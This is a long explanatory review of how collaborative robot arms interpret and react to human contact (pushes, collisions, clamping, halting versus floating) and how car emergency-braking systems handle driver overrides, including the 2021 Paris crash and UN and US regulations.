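Song and colleagues tuned the sensitivity by hand and want future versions to adapt to each user. Their trials are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method works. The planner treats every detected contact as a correction, so a person stumbling into the arm would reroute it just as a deliberate push does. Since the path always ends at the original goal, a person can't correct the goal by pushing the arm.

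### A push as evidence of what the person wants

With many controllers, an arm yields while somebody pushes it and then returns to its old path, so the person has to push again at the next obstacle. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that the robot should learn from the push instead. Somebody who presses the arm down towards one table may want it to stay low over the next table too.

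One method scores every path by features such as how close it stays to the table and how upright it keeps a cup. The score is R = θ·Φ, where Φ lists the path's features and θ lists their weights, meaning how much each feature matters. The person knows the right weights, and the robot has to estimate them.

A push gives the robot information about the weights because some pushes are more likely under one set than another. Losey and colleagues assume that people mostly push towards paths they would score higher, without changing the robot's path more than they need to:

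P(ξ_h | ξ_r; θ) ∝ exp(R(ξ_h; θ) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²)

The robot's planned path is ξ_r. The software bends this path in the direction of the push to get ξ_h, the path the person seems to want. The constant λ sets the penalty for large changes. An accidental push would be equally likely whatever the person wanted, so it should not change the weights.

After some approximations, the update is simple:

θ_new = θ_old + α·(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

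Each weight rises if the person's path has more of that feature, and falls if it has less. The constant α sets how fast the robot learns and is unrelated to the α in Song and colleagues' planner. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and follows it after the person lets go.

Suppose the weights are 0.2 for closeness to the table and 0.8 for an upright cup, and α is 0.4. A person pushes the arm down, which raises closeness by 0.5, but accidentally twists its wrist, which lowers uprightness by 0.2. The weight for closeness rises to 0.4, as they wanted, but the weight for uprightness falls to 0.72, so the robot now gives less priority to keeping the coffee from spilling.

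To avoid this, Losey and colleagues developed a second version that assumes each push is meant to correct one feature. It picks the feature the person most likely meant to correct, in this case closeness, and leaves the other weight at 0.8. In user studies with a Kinova arm, people performed the task better with a robot that learned from their pushes, and they preferred it.

### One push, many wishes

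A single push is ambiguous. Someone who presses the arm down may want it lower for the whole journey, lower only while it passes under a lamp, to put down the cup it is carrying, or to stop. Changing only one feature's weight at a time limits what the robot wrongly learns from an accidental twist of the wrist, but it still has to guess which feature the person meant. If none of its features matches what the person wanted, it will attribute the push to the wrong one.

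Further pushes help narrow down what the person meant. Li and Canberk (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, note that people often need several corrections to fix a complex movement, and that an early correction may set up a later one. In their experiments, people conveyed their goals best when the robot interpreted the corrections as a connected sequence.

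The timing of an intervention is also informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) analysed 876 corrections that 120 people made to a Kinova arm during pick-and-place tasks. One model learned only from the movement before each correction, assuming that people liked it less and less until they intervened. Another learned only from how the corrected path differed from the robot's plan.

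The model of the time before the correction was better at predicting when people would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. The model of the correction itself was good at inferring the intended goal. Combining them worked well for both tasks, including with people new to the system. Both models assumed only that the person preferred the corrected path to what the robot was about to do, not that it was ideal.

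These predictions could let a robot slow down before anybody has to touch it. But every movement in the data ended in a correction, so the models only had to predict when somebody would intervene, not whether. Wang also didn't use the models to control a robot.

### Halting first and interpreting afterwards

If a robot yields to an accidental touch, the person controls it without knowing. A stumbling worker would push the arm, and whatever it is holding, in the direction they fell. If the robot learns from pushes, the mistake would also affect its later movements. If a robot instead halts when somebody wanted to guide it, the person loses a few seconds and can push again.

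One of the two errors is usually worse than the other, and the evidence is weakest at the start of contact. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, after 50 milliseconds the network was only 1.3 times as likely to label a deliberate contact "deliberate" as it was to label a collision that way, so the label was very weak evidence. After 300 milliseconds, it was more than 100 times as likely. A network trained on the first moments of contact might do better early on, but it would still have less data than it would later.

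The wait for a good label is a reason to brake at every contact and interpret it afterwards. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels about 6 centimetres in the 250 milliseconds between the poor label and the good one, and many arms need about that long to stop anyway. Once it has the good label, the robot can stay still, yield or carry on. Stopping first is also tolerable for all three workers, though a rigid arm may obstruct the one trying to shove it away.

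Halting first also makes it easier to show that the robot is safe. A separate safety function can stop the arm regardless of how the contact is classified, so the classifier only determines what happens next. If the classifier could cancel a stop, people's safety would depend on its accuracy.

*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) also separates detecting a contact from deciding how to respond, but it does not infer intent. The robot registers every contact immediately, then stops or continues based only on the estimated force. This avoids stops for harmless bumps, but the robot would probably also continue after a light tap meant to pause it.

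The main drawback of halting first is that it interrupts people who work with the robot by touch. Suppose a worker nudges the arm ten times a minute while fitting a panel. If each halt and restart takes 1.5 seconds, the arm stands still for a quarter of the time. The worker also begins each nudge by pushing against a braking arm, which makes fine adjustments harder. Song and colleagues' planner would lose much of its appeal, since it is meant to change the path while the arm keeps moving.

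A robot can reasonably skip the halt when it has good evidence before contact that the touch will be deliberate. For example, a worker who holds an enabling device while guiding the arm has already signalled that they want to steer it, and a worker taking an object from the robot in a handover is expected to pull on it. Even then, the arm should move slowly and keep its force limits, because the worker may still trip.

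## Whether halting is the right response to contact

Halting first gives the software time to work out why somebody touched the robot, but if the arm is pressing against a person, that person has to wait too. The hardest case is when the arm comes down on a hand lying flat on a table. The contact monitor stops the arm within a few tenths of a second, but the brakes then lock, leaving the hand stuck between the table and an arm that nobody can easily push away.

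The case for halting at every contact rests on three premises:

- A halted robot adds no energy to the collision.
- A robot that stands still harms no one.
- A halt is simple enough for engineers to certify.

The premises about energy and stillness hold up well when a person can move away, but not when their hand is trapped. Factories still use plain stops mainly because of certification.

### The first impact and the pressing that follows

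*Safe Robot Reflexes* (Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, 2025) divides a collision into phases. Before contact, designers can reduce the danger with a slower, lighter or better padded arm. The first impact lasts about 10 to 20 milliseconds. The arm then presses on the person in a slower phase, and finally the robot has to return to its job without hitting anyone again.

A simple model of the first impact treats the person's flesh as a spring between two masses. The peak force is:

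F = v·√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body

Here v is the impact speed, k is the stiffness of the flesh, and the two masses are the effective masses of the arm and the body part at the point of contact. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses the same combination of masses to calculate how fast a robot can safely move. It recommends poses that reduce the arm's effective mass in the direction of a likely collision.

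Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a hand at a quarter of a metre per second, and the hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. If the hand is free to move and has a mass of 0.6 kilograms, the force peaks at 48 newtons after about 4 milliseconds. If the hand lies against a table, it behaves like a very large mass, and the force peaks at 119 newtons after about 10 milliseconds. In both cases, the force has usually peaked before the software detects the contact and changes what the motors do.

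Softer flesh leaves more time to react before the force peaks. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, the force on a braced body part peaks at 43 newtons after 27 milliseconds. This may help explain why *ReflexArc* found that a reaction could soften the first impact. The robot's padded skin detected the contact within 5 milliseconds, and the command to withdraw reached the motors within 10. The first peak was 14.3 newtons, compared with 21.6 when the delay was 20 milliseconds longer. But the test was a light blow against a box, and few robots have such skin.

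In the pressing phase, every controller has time to act, and it must, because a blocked arm falls further behind its planned position and its controller pushes harder to catch up. If a fairly soft controller adds 2 newtons for every millimetre of lag, an arm meant to move at 0.25 metres per second presses 50 newtons harder every tenth of a second. Vorndamme and colleagues attribute most real injuries by robots, and especially deaths, to this crushing rather than the initial blow.

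### Why a clamp needs no energy

Stopping the arm ends the crushing, which is why it became the standard reaction to contact. A force transfers energy only when something moves, so a stopped arm adds none. But the arm can still keep a person clamped, because holding a grip takes no energy, just as a closed vice holds a piece of wood without anyone turning the handle.

By the time the software detects contact, the arm has already compressed the flesh, and it presses deeper while it brakes. If it then holds its position, it keeps pressing. At a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, an arm that stops one millimetre too deep continues to press on the hand with 75 newtons. Vorndamme and colleagues call it clamping when the arm traps a body part for more than half a second, and warn that this can cause severe bruising.

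Stopping works well when the person can move away, because the impact pushes them clear of the arm or they step back. The stopped arm hits nobody else, and since it hasn't left its path, it can easily resume its motion.

### Holding, retracting, yielding and floating

A robot with powered motors can react to contact in several ways, each with its own control law:

| Reaction | Control law | What the arm does |
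|---|---|---|
| Hold position | q_d = q(t_c) | Stays where it was when the software detected the contact |
| Retract | x_d = x(t_c) + d·f/‖f‖ | Moves a fixed distance in the direction of the push |
| Yield to the push | q̇_d = α·τ_ext | Moves faster the harder the push |
| Float | τ = g(q) | Carries its own weight and otherwise gives way |

The subscript d marks a commanded value, and t_c is the moment of detection. The gripper's position is x, the person's force on the arm is f, and the retraction distance is d. As in the momentum observer, q stands for the joint angles, τ for the motor torque, τ_ext for the external torque and g(q) for the gravity torque.

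When a robot arm stops by holding its position, its motors stay active. If anything displaces the arm, the controller pulls it back to the commanded position like a spring, so a trapped person has to push against the motors.

Retracting moves the arm away from the contact without any effort from the person. It requires free space behind the arm and a good estimate of the force's direction, or the arm may hit someone else.

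Yielding, which engineers call admittance control, sets a joint's speed in proportion to the torque on it. With the gain α at 0.05, a push that puts 10 newton-metres on a joint turns it at 0.5 radians per second, so a point 60 centimetres from the joint moves at 0.3 metres per second. A collision can produce much more torque than a gentle push, and the arm may then move away very fast.

In floating mode, also called gravity compensation or "zero-g", the motors support the arm's weight but don't drive it toward a target. The arm keeps moving until contact and friction stop it, and a person can then push it aside by hand. But the software must be set to the correct weight for whatever the gripper holds. If the load is a kilogram heavier than the setting, gravity pulls the arm down with a force of about 10 newtons, possibly onto a trapped hand.

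An arm can also yield without leaving its path. The method that Haddadin and colleagues presented in 2008 changes the clock that the robot uses to follow its planned movement:

t_new = t_old + s·Δt

Without contact, the speed factor s is 1 and the arm moves normally. A push against the movement lowers s, and the arm stops when s reaches zero. A harder push makes s negative, so the arm retraces its path, which is likely to be clear because the arm has just travelled along it. On DLR's two-armed humanoid Justin, pushing one elbow slowed or reversed both arms, the hands, the torso and the neck together.

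### Tests on people in 2008

Haddadin and colleagues compared no reaction with four reactions: holding position, yielding, floating, and floating with extra motor torque that made the arm feel lighter. The arm first struck a weight on a spring, which stood in for a human arm, at 0.4 metres per second. The initial force peak was over in less than 25 milliseconds, and none of the reactions reduced it. Holding and yielding then broke the contact fastest, though the weight swung back and hit the robot again. A floating arm stayed in contact longer, but the force faded to zero within 0.4 seconds. Making the arm feel lighter hardly helped.

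The researchers then let the robot arm hit volunteers who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. At 0.7 metres per second against the chest, holding and floating both kept the force below about 75 newtons and ended it within a tenth of a second. With no reaction, the force would have exceeded 150 newtons, the limit proposed in ISO 10218 at the time. When the robot hit a volunteer's outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, the first peak in force stayed the same, but the force then fell to zero.

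The tests went up to 2.7 metres per second, more than ten times today's limit for reduced speed, and the researchers report no injuries. At the highest speeds, they could not repeat the conditions accurately enough to compare reactions.

Holding position worked as well as letting the arm float partly because the volunteers could move away. The only body part tested that could not move away belonged to a crash-test dummy. When the robot pushed the dummy's head at 0.2 metres per second, the bending force on the neck kept growing if the robot did not react and fell if the arm floated. Haddadin and colleagues don't report how holding position would have affected the neck.

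### Single and combined reactions in Munich

A later series of tests in Munich filled this gap. *IROS 2022 Experiment Description* gives the results for nine reactions of a Franka arm that struck a force gauge at four speeds. Springs and pads on the gauge imitated the abdomen, the calf and the forehead. With ten repetitions of each combination, the series comprised 1,080 collisions. These are some of the averages for the calf at a quarter of a metre per second:

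| Reaction | Peak force | Force after half a second | Time in contact | Top speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold position | 121 N | 54 N | Entire 2 s recording | 0 |
| Hold for 0.1 s, then retract | 121 N | Under 0.2 N | 161 ms | 0.08 m/s |
| Retract 9 cm | 118 N | Under 0.2 N | 60 ms | 0.21 m/s |
| Yield | 121 N | Under 0.2 N | 58 ms | 0.76 m/s |
| Yield for 2 cm, then hold | 119 N | Under 0.2 N | 58 ms | 0.66 m/s |
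| Float | 120 N | Under 0.2 N | 63 ms | 0.08 m/s |
| Float with a lightened arm | 121 N | Under 0.2 N | 56 ms | 0.33 m/s |

The peaks are almost the same, as the model of the first impact would suggest. The exception is one set of results at 0.15 metres per second against the imitation forehead, where each of the three combined reactions had a peak 16 to 21% lower than the simple reaction it starts with. This difference probably comes from the test set-up, because a robot that holds for a tenth of a second and then retracts doesn't start retracting until long after the force peaks, and up to then it does the same as one that only holds. A small difference in peak force between two reactions therefore isn't good evidence that one is safer.

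The reactions differ much more after the peak. An arm that held its position kept pressing on the calf for the whole recording, and the remaining force rose with impact speed, from 4 newtons at 0.04 metres per second to 54 newtons at 0.25. A faster arm compresses the spring further before the software detects the contact, and holding position then keeps the spring compressed.

At the highest speed, holding also exchanged at least about twice as much energy with the gauge as any other reaction. But the measure counts energy flowing in either direction, and for the halted arm it covers two full seconds of contact, so it may include a lot of slight trembling. The result therefore does not clearly refute the premise that a halted robot adds no energy. The persistent force is stronger evidence against halting.

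Yielding ended the contact quickly, but the arm then moved away at three times its approach speed and could have given someone standing behind it a worse blow than the first. Floating freed the gauge almost as quickly, and the arm drifted away at only 8 centimetres per second.

### When floating does not free the person

A floating arm moves away only if the compressed flesh or the person pushes it hard enough to overcome the robot's friction. In slow collisions, the push may be too weak. At 0.04 metres per second, the floating Munich arm still pressed on the imitation calf with a harmless 1.5 newtons after half a second.

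In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*, Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues (2023) compared floating with retracting on a three-legged robot whose legs can pinch like scissors. In a collision with the robot's platform, floating ended the contact 34 milliseconds after the reaction began, compared with 74 milliseconds for retracting. But when a leg clamped an object at 0.05 metres per second, floating did not release it. The researchers suggest that effects such as cogging, the tendency of a motor's magnets to hold it in certain positions, kept the leg closed.

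Retracting the platform by 5 centimetres released the clamp fastest. Also turning the platform by 5 degrees to open the pinching leg slowed the release. With retraction alone, the robot didn't need to know whether it had bumped into something or clamped it, a distinction the neural network got wrong in 15 to 20% of cases.

In all the tests, at speeds up to about 0.4 metres per second, the robot ended the contact within 130 milliseconds and the force never exceeded 70 newtons. The first platform impacts at 0.4 metres per second followed the same curve for the first 15 to 18 milliseconds, regardless of controller stiffness. Contact then ended at 55 milliseconds with the softest setting and at about 100 milliseconds with the stiffest.

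The robot starts retracting when the estimated force reaches 10 newtons. Retracting in the wrong direction would press harder on the person, so the robot treats an estimate of 40 newtons as a sign of this and floats instead. Mohammad and colleagues report that in the later series of 72 contacts, detecting and clearing a clamp took up to 300 milliseconds, and all forces stayed within the permitted limits.

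In the most recent experiment, Škerlj and Haddadin staged 30 collisions between a robot arm and a rigid surface, from three directions at 0.09 to 0.26 metres per second. Their software offers five reactions, but they tested only floating in these collisions. The arm relieved the force in 0.122 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.013 seconds. This was before the manufacturer's own monitor could intervene and lock the brakes, and the researchers describe locking the brakes as a clamping risk. Soft flesh might take longer to push the arm back. In Munich, the floating arm stayed in contact with the imitation abdomen about three times as long as with the forehead.

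### Matching the reaction to the situation

No single reaction did best in every test, so Vorndamme and colleagues propose that engineers choose reactions for each job before the robot starts work. They would list every kind of contact that could occur and consider what the robot is doing and holding, whether the contact could trap someone, whether the person intended it, how experienced that person is, and whether anything dangerous is nearby.

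For each kind of contact, the engineers identify possible injuries, such as cuts, bruises or torn skin, and set limits on quantities they can measure. They test candidate reactions under the worst conditions the job could produce. The robot may use only reactions that stay within every limit, and if none do, it must stop before the collision.

The researchers worked through an example in which an arm picks up an open container of screws and carries it across a table next to an experienced worker. The arm may be empty or carrying the container when it hits the worker's hand, and the hand may be free or trapped, which gives four situations. The arm can move at most 10 centimetres after contact, at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and can tilt the container by at most 10 degrees. The force on the hand must stay within the limits in the safety standards.

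They tested ten reactions in three ways. In the first, the arm came down on a force gauge at 0.23 metres per second. In the second, it struck an obstacle with a sideways lever, which twisted the gripper. In the third, it hit an obstacle above it, and the reaction drove it down towards the gauge, which stood in for a worker's hand.

Both versions of yielding, one form of retraction, and holding followed by retraction failed because the arm moved too fast afterwards. With plain yielding, the arm exceeded its own limits and shut down with an error. Another form of retraction hit the imitation hand below, but within the permitted force. Holding position and floating did best overall. When carrying the container, however, the lightened floating arm tilted it too far. A mixed reaction, in which the arm floated but the gripper kept its orientation, held the container upright.

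Holding position did well here even though it had kept pressing on the gauge in the earlier tests. The limit for a trapped hand is 140 newtons, so the arm can press on it with 50 newtons and still pass. The method limits how hard the arm presses but not how long the person stays trapped, and a time limit would favour floating here.

Vorndamme and colleagues based some of their limits on experience because there is too little injury data. They also assume one person, one contact at a time, and a known type of contact. Engineers can sometimes guarantee the type in advance, for instance by removing every surface against which the arm could trap a hand. Otherwise the robot has to determine it from its sensor data within milliseconds.

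### Freeing a trapped person

An arm that has stopped with its power on can still release a person it has trapped. The software can let the arm float so that the person can push it away, or it can reverse the arm along the path it came by. Neither is possible if the stop cuts the power. Pressing the emergency stop is therefore right while the arm is still moving, but pressing it after the arm has stopped may make the rescue harder.

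Opening the holding brakes takes electricity or a mechanical release. ISO 10218-1 has long required manufacturers to provide a way to move the joints without drive power in an emergency. On many industrial robots, a button opens the brakes of one joint or all joints and needs only a small supply of electricity. Other arms have a manual release at each joint, or brakes that slip if someone pushes hard enough.

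Opening a brake can also injure the trapped person, because gravity pulls on the released joint. If the shoulder brake opens while a hand is under the gripper, the weight of the whole arm may come down on the hand. Rescuers should support the arm before releasing a joint that lets them move it away from the person. A lone worker with one hand trapped may be unable to do this, or even to reach the release, so for them an arm that releases automatically is much safer than one that needs a rescuer.

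The robot also has to stay away from the person once they are free. On Škerlj and Haddadin's arm, a 10-newton push starts the recovery. This is convenient, but the push is weaker than the 15 newtons that triggered the reaction. A person who struggles to get free, or brushes against the arm while stepping back, could easily start the recovery by accident. In a workplace, it would be safer to require a separate confirmation from outside the danger zone before the arm recovers.

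### Why factories still use the plain stop

Researchers have had alternatives to the plain stop for two decades, but Vorndamme and colleagues report that industry has adopted none of the more complex ones. They blame this mainly on safety rules, which require anyone who installs a robot next to people to show that it is safe in every mode of operation. An arm that stops needs no further assessment of where it goes next, whereas retracting, yielding and floating all create new movements that could hurt someone.

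The standards offer little help with this assessment. ISO/TS 15066 assumed that a robot responds to contact by making a monitored stop, and Vorndamme and colleagues know of no complete method for designing and selecting other reactions that comply with the rules. They add that the rules treat unforeseen events as invalid operation, so a manufacturer who accounted for such events would risk being held negligent.

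A halt also needs less information, because the safety system only has to detect contact. The choice between holding and floating may also depend on whether a hand is trapped, what the gripper is carrying and who is standing behind the arm. Every sensor and program that supplies this information then has to be as reliable as the stop itself.

Even a correct force reading can lead to the wrong movement. Vorndamme and colleagues write the retraction law with a plus sign in front of the force, while Škerlj and Haddadin write it with a minus sign, presumably because they define the force in opposite directions. Mixing up the two conventions would drive the arm further into the hand, an error that can't occur if the program only brakes.

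The halt is worth keeping as a fallback because floating and retracting both need working motors, and the brakes close anyway if the power fails. On a heavy robot whose gears nobody can turn by hand, floating would achieve little, so a stop and an accessible brake release may be the best available protection. But a halt can still harm a trapped hand. Certification shows that the arm will stop reliably, and engineers still have to prevent clamping by other means, such as keeping hard surfaces away from the arm's path or limiting its speed.

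Vorndamme and colleagues want to make reactions other than halting certifiable by having engineers test them in advance. Software, perhaps including a learned program, could then choose only from the approved reactions. This would limit the damage from a bad choice, but a reaction approved for when a person's hand is free may still be wrong when the hand is trapped. The robot would therefore need to recognise the situation reliably.

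A fixed sequence would avoid that problem. The arm could brake at every contact, hold still for a tenth of a second and then float, without identifying what it had hit. Haddadin and colleagues recommended a similar sequence in 2008, in which the arm yields first and then floats. Vorndamme and colleagues tested ten reactions, and holding and floating did best individually, but they did not test holding followed by floating.

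## When a person's action cancels the machine's braking

Someone trapped under a robot arm may need its brakes released, and a driver may need to cancel the braking when a car brakes for no reason. Cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) brake by themselves when a crash seems imminent, and the driver can often cancel this. But if a driver panics and presses the accelerator by mistake, and the car's software treats this as a decision to drive on, the braking ends while the driver still needs it.

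### From detection to braking

An AEB system uses cameras, radar or both to measure the distance to whatever is ahead. Its software uses this distance to calculate the time to collision, the same quantity as the time-to-contact used for robot arms. As this time gets shorter, the car first warns the driver and then brakes.

Many countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union, apply *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020). The original version, which the UN has since amended, requires a car to warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before it brakes for another car, if it can predict the collision that early. For a pedestrian, the warning may start when the braking does. When it brakes, the system must command a deceleration of at least 5 metres per second squared.

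To stop just short of a stationary obstacle, a car has to start braking when the time to collision is:

t_brake = v/(2a)

Here v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. At 50 km/h and 5 m/s², the formula gives 1.4 seconds, so the warning has to come 2.2 seconds before the predicted crash. In a presentation on the UN rules, Seiniger (2021) likewise puts the typical start of braking at one to two seconds before the calculated crash.

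The driver might also steer around the obstacle, and the time this takes hardly depends on speed. Moving 1.8 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.85 seconds. Above roughly 30 kilometres per hour, a car that brakes at the same rate has to start braking while the driver could still swerve. Seiniger considers automatic braking safe once steering can no longer prevent the crash, but a fast car that waits that long may not stop in time. The original regulation requires an unladen car to avoid a stationary car at speeds up to 42 kilometres per hour, but allows one approaching at 60 to hit it at 35.

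### Which actions count as an override

Under Regulation 152, the driver can override the system "at any time through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor (a kick-down). Under the detailed rules, this can be any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as using the indicator switch. The manufacturer decides which actions count and gives the list to the organisation that tests the car.

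The rule depends on what the driver knows, but the car measures only pedal positions, steering angles and switch settings. Its software has to infer the driver's awareness from these, much as a robot arm's software has to infer what a person wants from a push.

An override ends one episode of braking, whereas an off switch disables the system until the car next starts. The United Nations allows an off switch if it takes at least two deliberate actions to use and doesn't work above 10 kilometres per hour, so a driver can't turn the system off in the middle of an emergency.

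### What the US standard requires

The American counterpart is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, published online in the eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

| | UN Regulation 152, original version | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver override | Required | No rule |
| Off switch | Allowed, with conditions | Banned, with exceptions |
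| Top test speed towards a stationary car, driver not braking | 60 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Contact with the stationary car at that speed | Allowed at up to 35 km/h | Not allowed |

FMVSS 127 neither requires nor forbids an override, so carmakers can decide whether a hard press of the accelerator cancels the braking. The tests don't cover this, because the test driver has to release the accelerator within half a second of the warning, unless cruise control is on.

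The ban on off switches for automatic emergency braking (AEB) has exceptions for police cars, towing, low-range four-wheel drive and situations where another of the car's systems would interfere with AEB. Carmakers petitioned for permission to fit a general off switch, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, refused because it said the standard already dealt with their concerns (NHTSA, 2024).

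Two tests check for false braking, in which a car brakes when it shouldn't. In one, the car drives at 80 kilometres per hour towards a steel plate like those road workers lay over trenches, which a radar might register as an obstacle. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. To pass, the automatic system must add less than 0.25 g of braking to whatever the driver applies. That limit is about 2.5 metres per second squared, which would slow the car by almost 9 kilometres per hour in one second.

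These tests cover a small part of what a car meets on the road. The track is dry and straight. The rules exclude bridges and overhead signs, so a car that brakes whenever it approaches a bridge could pass both tests.

### Why the driver should prevail

The driver may have information that the system lacks. Seiniger points out that AEB can't reliably detect a driver's intentions and often doesn't register the whole scene, so its prediction of a crash may be wrong. For example, a driver who is about to change lanes behind a turning car may safely accelerate towards it for a moment.

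False braking can cause a crash. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, one second apart, and the first car automatically brakes hard for no reason. If the second driver needs a second to react and then brakes equally hard, the two cars end up bumper to bumper. A slower reaction or weaker braking will cause a collision. An override at least lets the first driver cut the braking short.

The driver also remains responsible for the car. It would be hard to blame drivers for a collision they saw coming if the car stopped them from preventing it. But this responsibility justifies an override only if the driver understands what is happening and means to cancel the braking.

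### A mistaken override in Paris

In December 2021, an off-duty taxi driver in Paris unknowingly overrode his car's automatic braking. *Paris 13th*, a summary by BEA-TT, France's land transport accident investigator, describes what followed. The full report reconstructs the events from the car's data.

The driver was taking his family out in a Tesla Model 3. He slowed for two pedestrians, then pressed the accelerator gently to pass them. The car's automatic emergency braking (AEB) triggered, probably by mistake, and the speed dropped from 18 to 8 kilometres per hour. One of his daughters heard a short beep that sounded like a text message, but he noticed no warning. He probably mistook the sudden slowing for regenerative braking, in which an electric car's motor slows it when the driver eases off the accelerator. He pressed the accelerator harder, which ended the automatic braking after 0.29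 seconds.

The car then accelerated for about 20 seconds. The driver said he had tried to brake, even with both feet, but the data show that the brake pedal was not pressed and the accelerator was almost fully down. He steered towards some marker posts, hoping the AEB would stop the car, but the system was unavailable for eight seconds after the override. The car killed a cyclist at 118 kilometres per hour, then hit street furniture at about 140, injuring around 20 people.

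BEA-TT considers the pedal mistake the main cause and the accelerator override a contributing factor. It recommended that Tesla stop letting the accelerator cancel the braking, since speeding up makes little sense if there is an obstacle ahead. The investigators would still let steering and braking interrupt the system, because both can help avoid a crash. But they also asked the French government to propose removing the driver's override from Regulation 152 altogether, which goes further than this argument supports.

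Tesla (2025) replied that drivers would then have no way to end false braking, and that above 70 kilometres per hour a car behind could hit them with fatal results. The company also argued that Regulation 152 doesn't allow a car to ignore the accelerator. The regulation's original text is less clear, because it requires some means of override and gives the kick-down only as an example.

Speed accounts for much of this disagreement. At 18 kilometres per hour, the car in Paris could have stopped within a couple of metres, and an unnecessary stop would probably have harmed nobody, whereas one on a motorway could kill someone. A car could therefore let the accelerator cancel emergency braking only at high speed. But drivers sometimes have to get away at low speed too, for instance from a level crossing, so they would still need some other way to override the braking.

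According to BEA-TT, drivers need about a second to notice a danger, identify it, decide and act. In Paris, the warning and the braking began together, and the driver's press on the accelerator ended both within 0.29 seconds, so the press was almost certainly not a response to either. Software could require a new press after the driver has had time to take in the warning, but a driver who deliberately accelerates to overtake would then have to press twice and would lose speed in the meantime.

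### Pressing the wrong pedal

The Paris driver's second mistake was to keep pressing the accelerator, believing he was braking. BEA-TT explains this with a 1989 review by the psychologist Richard Schmidt. A driver can intend to press the brake and still hit the accelerator, just as a good basketball player sometimes misses the basket. The driver is by then concentrating on steering and doesn't notice. When the car speeds up, it feels as if the brakes have failed, so the driver presses harder.

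If a driver heading for a real obstacle tries to brake harder but presses the accelerator by mistake, a rule that lets the accelerator cancel automatic emergency braking (AEB) will end the braking the car has already begun. In a car with a kick-down override, a hard press on the accelerator has this effect, whereas a frightened squeeze on a three-position enabling device stops a robot.

A separate UN rule, Regulation 175, gives the car priority over the driver in some of these cases. It covers "acceleration control for pedal error", which uses sensors to detect objects in front of and behind the car. If the driver presses the accelerator hard with an obstacle close by, the system treats the press as a mistake and limits the acceleration. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as others to press the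 wrong pedal. The regulation came into force in June 2025, and UN treaty records list 59 parties.

The same foot movement can thus have opposite meanings under the two regulations. The conflict is limited because pedal-error systems mainly address cars that set off from rest, for example in a car park, where few drivers have a good reason to press the accelerator hard towards a wall. At higher speeds, a hard press may well be deliberate. This kind of pedal-error system would probably not have helped in Paris, because the car was already moving and there seems to have been nothing in front of it.

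### Proposals to change Regulation 152

The French ministry responsible for vehicle rules rejected the investigators' proposal to abolish the override. In its reply, DGEC (2025) argued that a safety system must not prevent drivers from controlling the car through conscious actions. But it agreed that the override in Paris should not have worked, and wanted the regulation to define "conscious" more precisely, so that the driver must be aware of the braking as well as the emergency. Awareness of the braking matters when the car brakes falsely, because then there is no emergency.

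France raised the matter with the UN working party on automated vehicles in September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), a record of the session, the French representative mentioned hundreds of reports to the country's market surveillance authority. The international carmakers' association, OICA, replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. It also questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of a crash at 140 kilometres per hour in a city.

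At the same session, Germany suggested work on AEB for pedestrians at night and on how AEB should handle pedal errors (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations*, 2025). Work on pedal errors might settle which rule should apply when a driver floors the accelerator during emergency braking.

In January 2026, the working party set up a group to revise Regulation 152. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* lists the group's tasks, which include higher speeds, pedestrians at night and whether cars can avoid false braking. The group has until September 2028 to deliver a text. OICA warned that wider tests could lead to more false braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026).

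In June 2026, Australia withdrew a proposal to drop the 0.8-second advance warning after others in the group raised safety concerns, according to the minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. An early warning gives drivers a chance to understand why the car is about to brake, so any override that follows is more likely to be deliberate.

### Crashes prevented and false braking

Strong evidence shows that AEB prevents crashes. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. The institute estimates that cars with AEB have 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and that systems that detect pedestrians reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. NHTSA expects FMVSS 127 to save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

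Finnish investigators examined 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023 that involved cars with AEB, and found that the system had started to brake in only two. A sample of fatal crashes leaves out those that AEB prevented, so this figure doesn't measure how well the systems work. But the crashes do show some of the systems' limits, such as the failure to detect crossing traffic in seven of them.

In eight of the Finnish crashes, or 11%, something the driver did prevented the system from braking. A driver's input can stop AEB from starting as well as cancel it once it has begun. The summary on GlobalAutoRegs doesn't specify the inputs. Some of these drivers may have been trying to steer clear, and others may have pressed the wrong pedal.

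False braking is much harder to quantify. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024) reported that NHTSA was investigating false activations while carmakers warned that FMVSS 127 would cause more of them. Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars in 2021 because a software fault could trigger emergency braking without cause. But complaints and recalls don't give a rate. Calculating one would require the distance driven and a count that includes unreported false braking. BEA-TT also notes that Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings guide many car buyers, tests whether AEB reacts to hazards but not whether it brakes when there is no hazard.

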